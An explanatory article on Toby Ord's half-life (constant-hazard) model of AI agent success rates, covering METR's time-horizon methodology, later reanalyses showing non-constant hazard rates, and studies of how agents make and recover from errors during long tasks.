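# Toby Ord's half-life model of AI agent success rates

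## METR's time horizons and the question Ord asked

Toby Ord's half-life model describes how AI agents fail at long tasks. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, so that it can work through many steps without a person prompting each one. In May 2025 Ord, a philosopher, proposed that an agent runs a fixed risk of failure for every minute that a task would take a skilled human. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task length increased by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. Ord gave up the fixed rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data and found that success on long tasks fell more slowly than the model predicts. The data came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do.

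### How METR builds a time horizon

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, but it is hard to say what 60% on a test means for actual work. In METR's March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues instead measured how long tasks could get before an agent failed half the time. They defined a task's length as its human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete it.

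Their suite had 170 tasks. The 66 shortest are single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from one minute to around 30 hours, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. The last seven tasks, from a suite called RE-Bench, are research engineering problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

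METR measured human times by paying professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, with bonuses for speed. The paper draws on more than 800 of these timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow worker raises less than an ordinary mean. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable timing. Failed attempts are not counted, and this matters because only 286 of 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures and found that the agents' horizons were 28–47% longer.

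The agents then tried the same tasks, about eight times each, and METR scored every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR set the passing threshold at roughly human performance, so a run that gets most of the way to the threshold usually counts as a failure.

For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to these passes and fails:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, S(t) is the predicted chance that the agent completes a task of that length, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and S(t) is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon, or T50. The larger the exponent β, the more sharply success falls around h as tasks get longer. The curve is called log-logistic because it is an ordinary S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of human time.

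The same curve can be used to calculate other horizons. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is T80 = h × (1/4)^(1/β). The best model in the 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a T50 of 59 minutes and a T80 of about 15 minutes. The ratio is roughly four to one, so its β was close to 1. With that β, the model's predicted chance of success is about one in three on a two-hour task and one in nine on an eight-hour task.

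The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot fit the data at high and low success rates independently. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa explained that an agent's T80 can fall when the agent gets better at tasks it rarely solves, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. T80 is therefore only partly an independent measurement. METR chose the log-logistic form largely because it was simple and quick to fit, and the data did not require it.

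### The trend, then and now

The horizons of the best models released from 2019 to early 2025 doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. T80 doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues reasonably trusted this growth rate more than any single horizon. Tasks with the same human time vary a lot in how hard they are for agents, and a suite with too many easy ones will raise every model's horizon together while leaving the growth rate about the same. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

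Both the pace and the suite have changed since. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger suite was adequate for only a few months. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the T50 for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is that wide because the model failed too few tasks to show clearly where its success curve bends. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Cotra counted 14 that it solved at least some of the time. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current figures, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

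The human time measurements are also weakest for long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks in the 1.1 suite have an expert's estimate instead of a usable timing, and Cotra notes that the times for long tasks are more often guesses.

METR answered on 20 November 2026 with a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a human work week, a comparison taken from the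 news site The Information, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier doubling time of seven months. A forum post on the January release, *METR Time Horizons*, had already inferred tenfold yearly growth from the 1.1 data.

These numbers apply to work that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that in the same update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires judgment, and its staff found none of the results useful.

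### What a horizon means

In his January note for METR, Kwa defined a horizon as the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. An eight-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a person eight hours, though people often take it to mean that an agent can run unattended for that long. Kwa added that agents are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve. An agent might finish an eight-hour task in a few hours, or fail at it in ten minutes.

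The professionals METR timed were new to each task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, not to someone who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to make a handful of fixes to METR's own software. The kind of work makes an even larger difference. Kwa puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

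A 50% time horizon could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length, or that it always solves half of them and never the other half. METR describes the truth as somewhere in between. An agent running GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, was tested on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. Human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a machine.

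Even so, human time predicts success well across the suite. In the 2025 data, the correlation between the logarithm of a task's human time and the models' average success on it had a magnitude of 0.91. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI from the pattern of passes and fails, they found that difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost steadily elsewhere. On their account, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. This poses a difficulty for any theory that, like Ord's, measures the rate of failure per minute of human time.

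### Success curves and hazard rates

Ord interpreted METR's results using ideas from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event such as a death, a mechanical failure or a divorce to occur. This section uses two terms from the field, which a bicycle ride can illustrate.

Suppose a hundred cyclists set out on a road covered in broken glass, and a puncture ends a cyclist's ride. The share still riding, plotted against distance, is a survival curve. If 80 riders pass the 10-kilometre marker and 60 pass the 20-kilometre marker, the curve falls in a straight line, because 20 riders drop out in each stretch. But the risk of a puncture has risen from a fifth in the first stretch (20 of 100 riders) to a quarter in the second (20 of 80). If the risk had stayed at a fifth, 64 riders would have reached the second marker.

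The hazard rate is a rider's chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. It equals −S′(t)/S(t), the speed at which the curve is dropping divided by the share of riders left. Glass scattered evenly along the road gives a constant hazard. The hazard rises if the tyres wear thin during the ride, and falls if most of the glass lies near the start.

An AI agent's progress through a task is measured in human time, meaning the time a person would take to do the same work, rather than the agent's own running time. METR's S(t), the share of tasks an agent completes plotted against human time, serves as the survival curve. A plainer name for it is the "success curve".

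METR tests its agents on many separate tasks of different lengths and records only whether each attempt succeeded, not when it failed. Estimating a hazard rate from these scores requires assuming that an agent is about as likely to fail in the first hour of a two-hour task as in a one-hour task. That may be roughly true, but the scores cannot confirm it.

### Two eight-hour tasks in a row

If an agent has a T50 of eight hours and a β near 1, METR's curve gives it about a one in three chance of completing a 16-hour task and a one in five chance of completing a 32-hour task. Ord thought this decline needed explaining, though people who follow benchmarks would expect it because longer tasks are harder. A person who can do one day's skilled work can generally do a second day's, and we don't usually think the second day requires more talent.

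One reply is that a long task is different from a series of short ones. METR says that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is doing a one-hour task a thousand times, not doing a thousand-hour task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. The sixteen-hour task may therefore require something that the eight-hour task never tests, such as keeping track of a plan.

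This is partly right, but METR's rule is meant for work that many people could do in parallel. Debugging can't be divided that way, but one worker still does it in stages, starting the second eight hours where the first eight ended. Why, then, can't an agent that completes an eight-hour task complete a sixteen-hour one by doing two in a row? Ord answered that the longer task may require no more skill, and that the agent may fail more often only because it has twice as many chances to fail.

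## The constant-hazard model

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) models a long task as a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt. Longer tasks have more steps, so if every step carries the same risk of failure, an agent's success rate falls exponentially with the time the task takes a human. A single number, the half-life, then describes each agent.

### From steps to a half-life

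Suppose each step takes a person d minutes, and an agent that has got through the earlier steps always has the same chance q of getting through the next. A task of t minutes contains t/d steps. The agent must pass all of them, so its chance of success is

S(t) = q^(t/d)

At the 50% horizon this equals one half, which means that q^(1/d) = 2^(−1/T50). Substituting gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

The step length and the chance per step no longer appear in the formula, so T50 is the only number left to measure. Ord called it the agent's half-life because radioactive atoms decay in the same pattern. The hazard rate, −S′(t)/S(t), is ln 2/T50 throughout the task. For a half-life of one hour, that is a risk of failure of about 1.2% per minute of human time.

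Ord described the steps as independent, but the derivation needs only a slightly weaker assumption. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the same product of probabilities in *The Ineliminable Anchor* to work out how often people should check an agent's work. They point out that the product requires only the chance of passing each step given that all the earlier ones went right, so the steps need not be independent.

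Under a constant hazard rate, an agent's chance of completing a task doesn't depend on how the task is divided into steps, and the steps don't have to be equal. An agent with a half-life of one hour passes a ten-minute task 89% of the time and six of those in a row 50% of the time, the same as one 60-minute task. It passes a 20-minute task 79% of the time and forty one-minute tasks in a row 63% of the time, so it passes all of them 50% of the time. In general, S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b), where S(t) is the chance of passing a task of length t. Exponential curves are the only smooth success curves with this property.

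Constant hazard is a strong assumption because it makes a 20-minute task as risky as ten two-minute tasks in a row. An agent that passes 90% of two-minute tasks should therefore pass only 35% of 20-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty hardly changes as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with that prediction.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 90% becomes 81%, 50% becomes 25%, and 10% becomes 1%. The risk of failure at any moment also doesn't depend on how long the agent has already worked. If an agent with a one-hour half-life has completed three hours of a task without failing, it has a 50% chance of getting through the fourth, just as it had for the first. Ord thought this would be "a surprising and interesting property for reasoning agents". After three hours, a person usually understands a job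 better or has begun to lose track of it, and either would change the risk.

### Monday and Tuesday

Ord uses the constant-hazard model to explain why an agent that can do eight hours of work can't do sixteen. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is too low to call it capable of a two-day task. It also falls short under a stricter standard, since an 80% chance of completing Monday's work becomes a 64% chance over the two days.

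When a person does the work, a second day seems to add no risk of failure because we imagine a worker who rarely fails. Someone with a 99% chance of getting through one day has a 98% chance of getting through two.

METR's log-logistic curve also declines with task length, but much more slowly on long tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using its original T50 of 59 minutes, the constant-hazard model gives a one in four chance of success on a two-hour task and one in 280 on an eight-hour task. METR's curve gives one in three and one in nine.

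### Horizons at higher reliability

The half-life also fixes every other horizon. Setting S(T_p) = p and taking logarithms gives

T_p / T50 = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the half-life. As a rough check, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so three stretches of that length make up about one half-life. The last column of the table gives the horizons for the same success rates on METR's curve with β = 1.

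| Success rate | Share of T50, constant hazard | With a T50 of 8 hours | With the same T50, log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 2 h 35 min | 2 h |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1 h 13 min | 53 min |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 7 min | 5 min |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 42 seconds | 29 seconds |

Beyond 99%, each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, because tolerating a tenth of the risk leaves room for only about a tenth of the work. (Ord's paper misprints the last ratio as 1/70, and the version on Ord's website has it right.)

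In 2025, researchers could check only one of these ratios, the one for the 80% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

### Ord's evidence

Ord added an exponential curve to METR's plots of success against task length for six agents, each of which already showed METR's own fitted curve. The exponential fitted some agents better than METR's curve and others worse, and Ord judged that it did roughly as well overall. The paper gives no fitting method or measure of fit, so readers can judge the fit only from the plots. Ord asked for a formal statistical comparison as further work.

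The data include too few tasks for a plot to do much to distinguish the exponential curve from METR's. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at roughly 60% of attempts on tasks of one to two hours and at none on tasks of two to four hours. An exponential curve with a half-life of 59 minutes falls from 49% to 24% over the first range and from 24% to 6% over the second, so it is too low in the first and too high in the second. METR's curve misses in the same directions.

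Ord argued for the exponential on grounds of simplicity. It is the simplest curve in survival analysis, with one adjustable parameter where the log-logistic has two. If both fit about equally well, Ord argued, the exponential is much more likely to be right. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in a February 2026 note, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which describes the constant rate as having been "the default, or null hypothesis".

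In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton proposed another one-parameter curve as an alternative to the exponential, based on a rule for predicting contests, such as chess games, from the strengths of the two sides. An agent of strength h succeeds at a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). This is METR's curve with β fixed at 1, and Hilton found that it explained the data about as well with one parameter fewer. Ord liked removing a parameter but found the mechanism odd, because in Hilton's derivation success depends on a single contest between the agent's best draw and the task's best draw. He thought it more natural for an agent to face a series of challenges of varying difficulty, and called the constant-hazard model "a first order approximation to what is going on".

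Later work by METR gives some support to models with few parameters. METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted various curves to the rest and predicted the missing results. The best predictions came from a log-logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents, which leaves each agent with a single parameter of its own. METR didn't include the exponential in that comparison, so the result doesn't support the exponential in particular.

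### The 80% horizon, before and after METR's correction

Ord's one numerical test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The constant-hazard model predicts that its T80 is 0.32 times its T50, or 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, or 0.25 times T50. Ord considered the prediction close, and within the margin of error for such noisy results.

It was also one of the more favourable cases. The constant-hazard model predicts that 50% horizons are three times as long as 80% horizons. Kwa and colleagues had described them as roughly five times as long, and the later version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), put the figure at four to six times.

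Part of the discrepancy came from a mistake by METR. When METR fitted h and β to an agent's passes and fails, it included a penalty on β², a form of regularization, which discourages extreme parameter values. The penalty favoured small values of β and so made every curve too shallow. METR found that this had generally lowered the 80% horizons, and corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026.

Li and colleagues give Claude 3.7 Sonnet a corrected T50 of about 55 minutes and a corrected T80 of about 20 minutes on METR's original suite, a ratio of 0.36. From the corrected T50, the constant-hazard model predicts a T80 of 18 minutes, which is two minutes too short. Its prediction from the old figures was four minutes too long. Hilton's curve, which requires a ratio of exactly 0.25, matched the old figures almost perfectly but fits the corrected ones less well than Ord's model does.

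I would not read much into a two-minute miss.

The corrected figures are rounded and describe one agent, and both horizons come from the same fitted curve. The strongest agents also have a very different ratio of T80 to T50. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a T50 of just under 12 hours and a T80 of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.10. For that T50, the constant-hazard model predicts a T80 of almost four hours.

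Some of that gap comes from the test suite. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and those failures flattened its curve. When METR changed the data so that the agent passed every task under 15 minutes, T50 fell to nine hours and T80 rose to over two hours, a ratio just over 0.2. Errors in the measured human times probably lower T80 as well. Ord's comparison therefore holds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet after the correction, but the ratio of 0.32 doesn't hold for agents in general.

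### What Ord claimed, and how firmly

The exponential is useful even if it is somewhat wrong, because anyone who knows an agent's T50 can mentally estimate its chance of success on a task of another length. The estimate will be reasonable for lengths near T50.

Ord also proposed that the failure rate actually is roughly constant on METR's tasks. He said he was not claiming a precisely constant rate, only that "something like this appears to be roughly true or stochastically true". He called the results "merely suggestive" and left open whether they extend to other task suites. He also noted that human success fell more slowly than the model predicts, and that a mix of task difficulties could hide a constant rate within each task.

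Ord took the model's fit as "indirect evidence" that tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed. He added that this suggests current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

An exponential success curve doesn't show that an agent never repairs its mistakes. One agent might make a mistake every 100 minutes of human time on average and never repair any. Another might make one every ten minutes on average but repair nine out of ten. Both would make a fatal mistake every 100 minutes on average, so they would have the same exponential success curve, with a half-life of 69 minutes. METR's scores already include any recovery during a run, and a constant hazard rate is compatible with almost any amount of recovery.

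Transcripts are better evidence of whether agents recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Twelve of the GPT-4 runs failed because the agent repeated an action that had already failed, compared with two of the o1 runs. Failures from giving up too early rose from eight to 16. The samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks, but the results suggest that agents were getting better at adapting to mistakes while still failing for other reasons.

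### Cutting the hazard rate

Under constant hazard, halving the hazard rate doubles the time horizon at every success rate, including the half-life (T50). A hazard rate that halves every seven months would therefore explain why METR found nearly identical doubling times for T50 and T80. The similarity is weak evidence for the model, because a log-logistic curve with a fixed β gives the same result.

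The web version of *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* includes a paragraph that is not in the paper. In it, Ord claims that cutting the hazard rate by some factor at all times lengthens every horizon by that factor, "whatever the survival curve is", because the whole curve stretches horizontally. Ord calls the relationship "bidirectional", meaning that no other change could lengthen all the horizons by that factor. On this reasoning, METR's equal doubling times suggest that agents' hazard rates halve every seven months, whether or not the rate is constant within a task.

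Halving an agent's hazard rate doubles its time horizon at every success rate if the hazard rate is constant, but not in general. Any success curve can be written as S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the total hazard the agent has accumulated by time t. If the hazard rate is halved everywhere, the agent reaches a given success rate when the old total would have been twice as large. With a constant rate, the total grows in proportion to t, so this takes twice as long. If the rate falls as 1/√t, the total grows as √t, so doubling it takes four times as long and every horizon quadruples. If the rate rises in proportion to t, the total grows as t², and every horizon lengthens by a factor of only about 1.4.

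On other curves, the horizons can grow by different factors. On METR's curve with β = 1, for example, halving the hazard rate triples T50 but multiplies T80 by only 2.25.

The error comes from overlooking that stretching a success curve to twice its length delays the hazard rate as well as halving it, so the new rate at two hours is half the old rate at one hour. The delay matters unless the old rate was the same at both times. The reverse inference, that doubling every horizon requires halving the hazard rate, fails for the same reason. If the hazard rate falls as 1/√t, a cut of about 29% doubles every horizon. Whenever the hazard rate declines during a task, as Ord now believes it does, doubling every horizon requires cutting the rate by less than half.

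## Whether the failure rate changes during a task

The constant-hazard model leaves no room for an agent that finds its feet during a task or slowly loses track of it. The Weibull curve does, by adding one parameter, k, to the exponential:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k = 1, this is Ord's half-life formula. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k−1), so it falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. At k = 0.6, for example, it drops by about a quarter each time the human time doubles.

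### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's retraction

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's results. He repeated the analysis in February with newly released data and got much the same answer. Across tasks, k was below 1 for every agent. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Hamilton found no link between k and model size. Better models had longer horizons because their curves stretched to the right while keeping about the same shape.

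The table shows the success rates that these values of k give for an agent, or a person, with a T50 of eight hours.

| Human time | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 64 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate on 4 February because k was significantly below 1 for every agent. He concluded that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". A better fit alone would not have been enough evidence, since a curve with two parameters always fits at least as well as its one-parameter special case.

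Hamilton also found that METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, though the two differ greatly at 99% reliability. This better fit doesn't support a constant failure rate, because METR's curve usually has a falling hazard rate too. With β = 1, its hazard rate is 1/(T50 + t), which falls to half its starting value when t reaches T50.

Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord because it had an excellent T50 but only an average T80. A flatter curve, with a k closer to that of humans, would explain this combination, but the agent's fitted k was close to that of other agents. Ord suspected noise. A mistake in METR's fitting may also have contributed, since a penalty that METR had not yet found was lowering its T80 figures, while Hamilton fitted his curves directly to the runs.

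### The comparison with people

Ord had noticed in 2025 that people's success rate fell unusually slowly as tasks got longer. In METR's data, it fell to 50% for tasks of about an hour and a half. A constant half-life of that length would give a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord's essay gives 6% instead of 0.4%, but that is the figure for six hours. A Weibull curve with k = 0.37 and the same T50 gives 22% at 12 hours.

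To produce a lower k, people would have to get better at avoiding or repairing mistakes during a task, perhaps because they came to understand the job. Repairing a steady share of mistakes would not be enough, because it lowers the hazard rate by the same factor throughout the task, which lengthens the horizons but leaves k unchanged.

The human curve may also fall more slowly than an exponential simply because it pools people of different ability. Ord pointed out that this would happen even if each person had a constant hazard rate, because the successes on long tasks would come mostly from the strongest people. This problem doesn't affect the AI agents, because each agent has its own curve.

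Kwa added another reason in his January note for METR, where he wrote that the people METR timed often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If these failures are about equally common on short and long tasks, they lower the success rate on tasks that people could easily have done, which flattens the curve and lowers k. If people mostly gave up on long tasks, that would raise k instead. The value of 0.37 is therefore weak evidence that people and agents fail in different ways.

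### How mixed difficulty imitates a falling hazard

Hamilton's k describes the curve across tasks. Because METR's one-hour and eight-hour tasks are different tasks, a curve drawn through their success rates can flatten even if the hazard rate is constant within each task.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks in a suite and 160 minutes on the other half. Its pooled T50 is about 30 minutes. A single half-life of 30 minutes would predict a 2.5% success rate on 160-minute tasks, but the agent's actual rate is 25%, because it fails almost all the hard tasks of that length and passes half the easy ones. A hazard rate calculated from the pooled curve would fall from 3.7% per minute at the start to 0.4% at 160 minutes, although the rate is constant within every task.

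The same thing would happen on the road covered in broken glass if half the cyclists had thin tyres. Those riders would drop out early, and the rest would look as if they had learned to avoid the glass.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay, but his retraction doesn't return to it.

Tasks that take humans the same time differ greatly in difficulty for agents. Nguyen and Fithian looked at METR's data on repeated attempts by one agent at the same task. In 83% of these sets of attempts, the agent either passed every time or failed every time. That share would be about 60% if an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human.

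Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out how much a curve across tasks can reveal about the hazard within a single task. In Zhao's model, all tasks share the same within-task Weibull k, but each has its own difficulty, a constant that multiplies its hazard rate throughout the task. Mixing difficulties can flatten the pooled curve but can't steepen it, so the curve gives only a lower bound on the within-task k. If k across tasks is 0.6, the within-task k could be 0.6, but it could also be 1 or 2, and measuring the curve more precisely would not narrow that range.

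For METR's log-logistic curve, the lower bound on the within-task k is β. If T80 is less than a quarter of T50, β is below 1, and the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. If the ratio is above a quarter, the hazard must be rising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's corrected ratio of 0.36 would imply a rising hazard, while Claude Opus 4.6's ratio of 0.10 allows any k of 0.6 or more.

These bounds depend on which curve is fitted. In METR's 1.0 data, which cover the original 170 tasks, Zhao's estimate of β is above 1 for 15 of 32 agents. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for all of his agents, and the data hardly favour one kind of curve over the other.

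### Running the same task twice

Running an agent on the same tasks more than once gives information that the success curve lacks. An agent might succeed in 50% of single runs at a given task length because every task is a coin flip for it, or because it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Two runs at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% of the time in the second.

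Zhao's test uses the fact that an agent is as likely to pass a task twice as to pass a task with double the total hazard once. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling a task's length doubles its total hazard. An agent should therefore pass one-hour tasks on both of two runs as often as it passes two-hour tasks on one run, for any mix of difficulties. In the example with half-lives of 10 and 160 minutes, the agent passes 30-minute tasks on both runs 39% of the time, the same rate at which it passes 60-minute tasks on a single run.

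If the hazard rises within a task, the total doubles sooner, so the matching task is less than twice as long; it is more than twice as long if the hazard falls. In general it is 2^(1/k) times as long, so Zhao can estimate the within-task k from this ratio.

In METR's public data, no agent's 95% interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard rate. This does not rule out a falling hazard rate, because some of the intervals are wide enough to include one.

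The results for the strongest agents, those with a T50 of at least 100 minutes, suggest a rising hazard. For all five in the 1.0 data, the entire interval for the within-task k was in the range that indicates a rising hazard, with estimates between about 2.3 and 4.1. These estimates use only comparisons between runs that METR started at different times, because runs launched together might succeed or fail together due to a shared technical problem, and that agreement could look like a rising hazard in the test.

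Results from the enlarged 1.1 suite are less consistent. Only five of its ten strongest agents had enough runs from different batches, and estimates for three of those five pointed to a rising hazard. When Zhao used every pair of runs, estimates for nine of the ten did. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed while being timed, none did. Having fewer tasks widens the intervals, which may account for part of the change. But the typical estimate also moved closer to a constant rate, with the median 1/k across all 20 agents rising from 0.66 to 0.78. The 1.1 data aren't an independent check on the earlier result, because the two releases share 155 tasks.

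Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's work on the same data, which Zhao cites, supports the same conclusion. He measured the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four runs, and found it was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than T50. Under a constant hazard rate, it would be four times shorter.

The test requires some assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. For any given task, runs from different batches must be independent, and the mix of difficulties must be the same at every task length. The estimates also assume that success across tasks follows METR's log-logistic curve. Random errors in the human times are less of a worry, because they would tend to hide a rising hazard.

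Most importantly, estimating a hazard rate from METR's scores requires assuming that a long task behaves like a short one continued. If it doesn't, a k above 1 may mean only that long tasks are harder than their length suggests. For example, a four-hour task might need a cleverer idea from the first minute. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which is one sign that difficulty doesn't increase steadily with the time a task takes humans.

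Researchers could distinguish these explanations by running agents on versions of the same task that differ in length, but each of METR's tasks has only one length. Ord was right to stop describing METR's success curves as exponential. In his retraction, he also claims that an agent's hazard rate declines as it works. That doesn't follow from the curves, and for the strongest agents the repeated runs suggest the opposite.

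### Scoring agents step by step

A more direct approach is to score every step of a run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

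Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, though this decline almost disappeared in very large models. Accuracy dropped further as the researchers added more errors to the history, apparently because the models continued the pattern of wrong answers. This effect was no smaller in larger models.

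Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate with a history full of errors as with an error-free one. METR's strongest agents run on reasoning models, so the effect probably does not explain any rise in their hazard rates.

Past errors affect the hazard rate only if the agent can still complete the task after making them. The rate is calculated over runs that have not yet failed, so if the first mistake ruins a task, later mistakes don't affect it.

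*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and Mittal concluded that the hazard rate was rising. But the models rarely recovered after a first error. If errors are permanent, accuracy per step will fall during a run even under a constant hazard rate, because more runs will already have gone wrong by the later steps. In the same experiments, an exponential curve described the decline in overall success better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

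*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured hazard more carefully by scoring each part of an answer separately. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed 400 records one at a time. It had to number each record, do a short sum and flag any record it had seen before. The hazard rate for flagging repeats rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. The rate for sums stayed roughly level, and the model never lost count in 8,000 steps.

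The task's design caused part of the rise. Some late records repeated ones from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could not happen near the start. Late in a run, the model was no more likely than early on to miss repeats from 5 or 40 steps back, but it raised many more false alarms, perhaps because it had more records to confuse. An agent's failure rate can evidently rise for one part of a job while staying flat for another, and it can rise because the work gets harder, even when the agent's ability hasn't declined.

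Serval also tested recovery by secretly adding ten to the model's count. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number without correcting it. When Serval put the right number before each new record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

Recovery is more common in realistic work, at least for stronger models. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later repaired about 19% of its faulty steps on two tests of tool use. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by more capable agents. The agents recovered without help from 55% of their errors on computer-use tasks and 33% on web tasks, typically within two or three steps. On computer-use tasks where all three models compared made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 44% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64%.

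An improvement of this kind would lower the hazard rate throughout a task, so it would lengthen an agent's horizons without changing k. Hamilton found this pattern as models improved.

Agents would have to get better at recovering from errors as they worked for the hazard to fall within a task. Duan and colleagues found a hint of this. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of later errors of other types. The agents may have learned from the first repair, but the same pattern could arise because some types of error are easier to fix than others. An error that an agent has fixed is more likely to be of an easy type, so later errors of that type would tend to be easy to fix too.

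The timing of errors is another hint. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined the records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. If faults arrived at a constant rate, they would come that early only on tasks the systems almost always failed. Such tasks may well dominate the sample, since it includes only failed runs. The early faults also left plenty of time for repair. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

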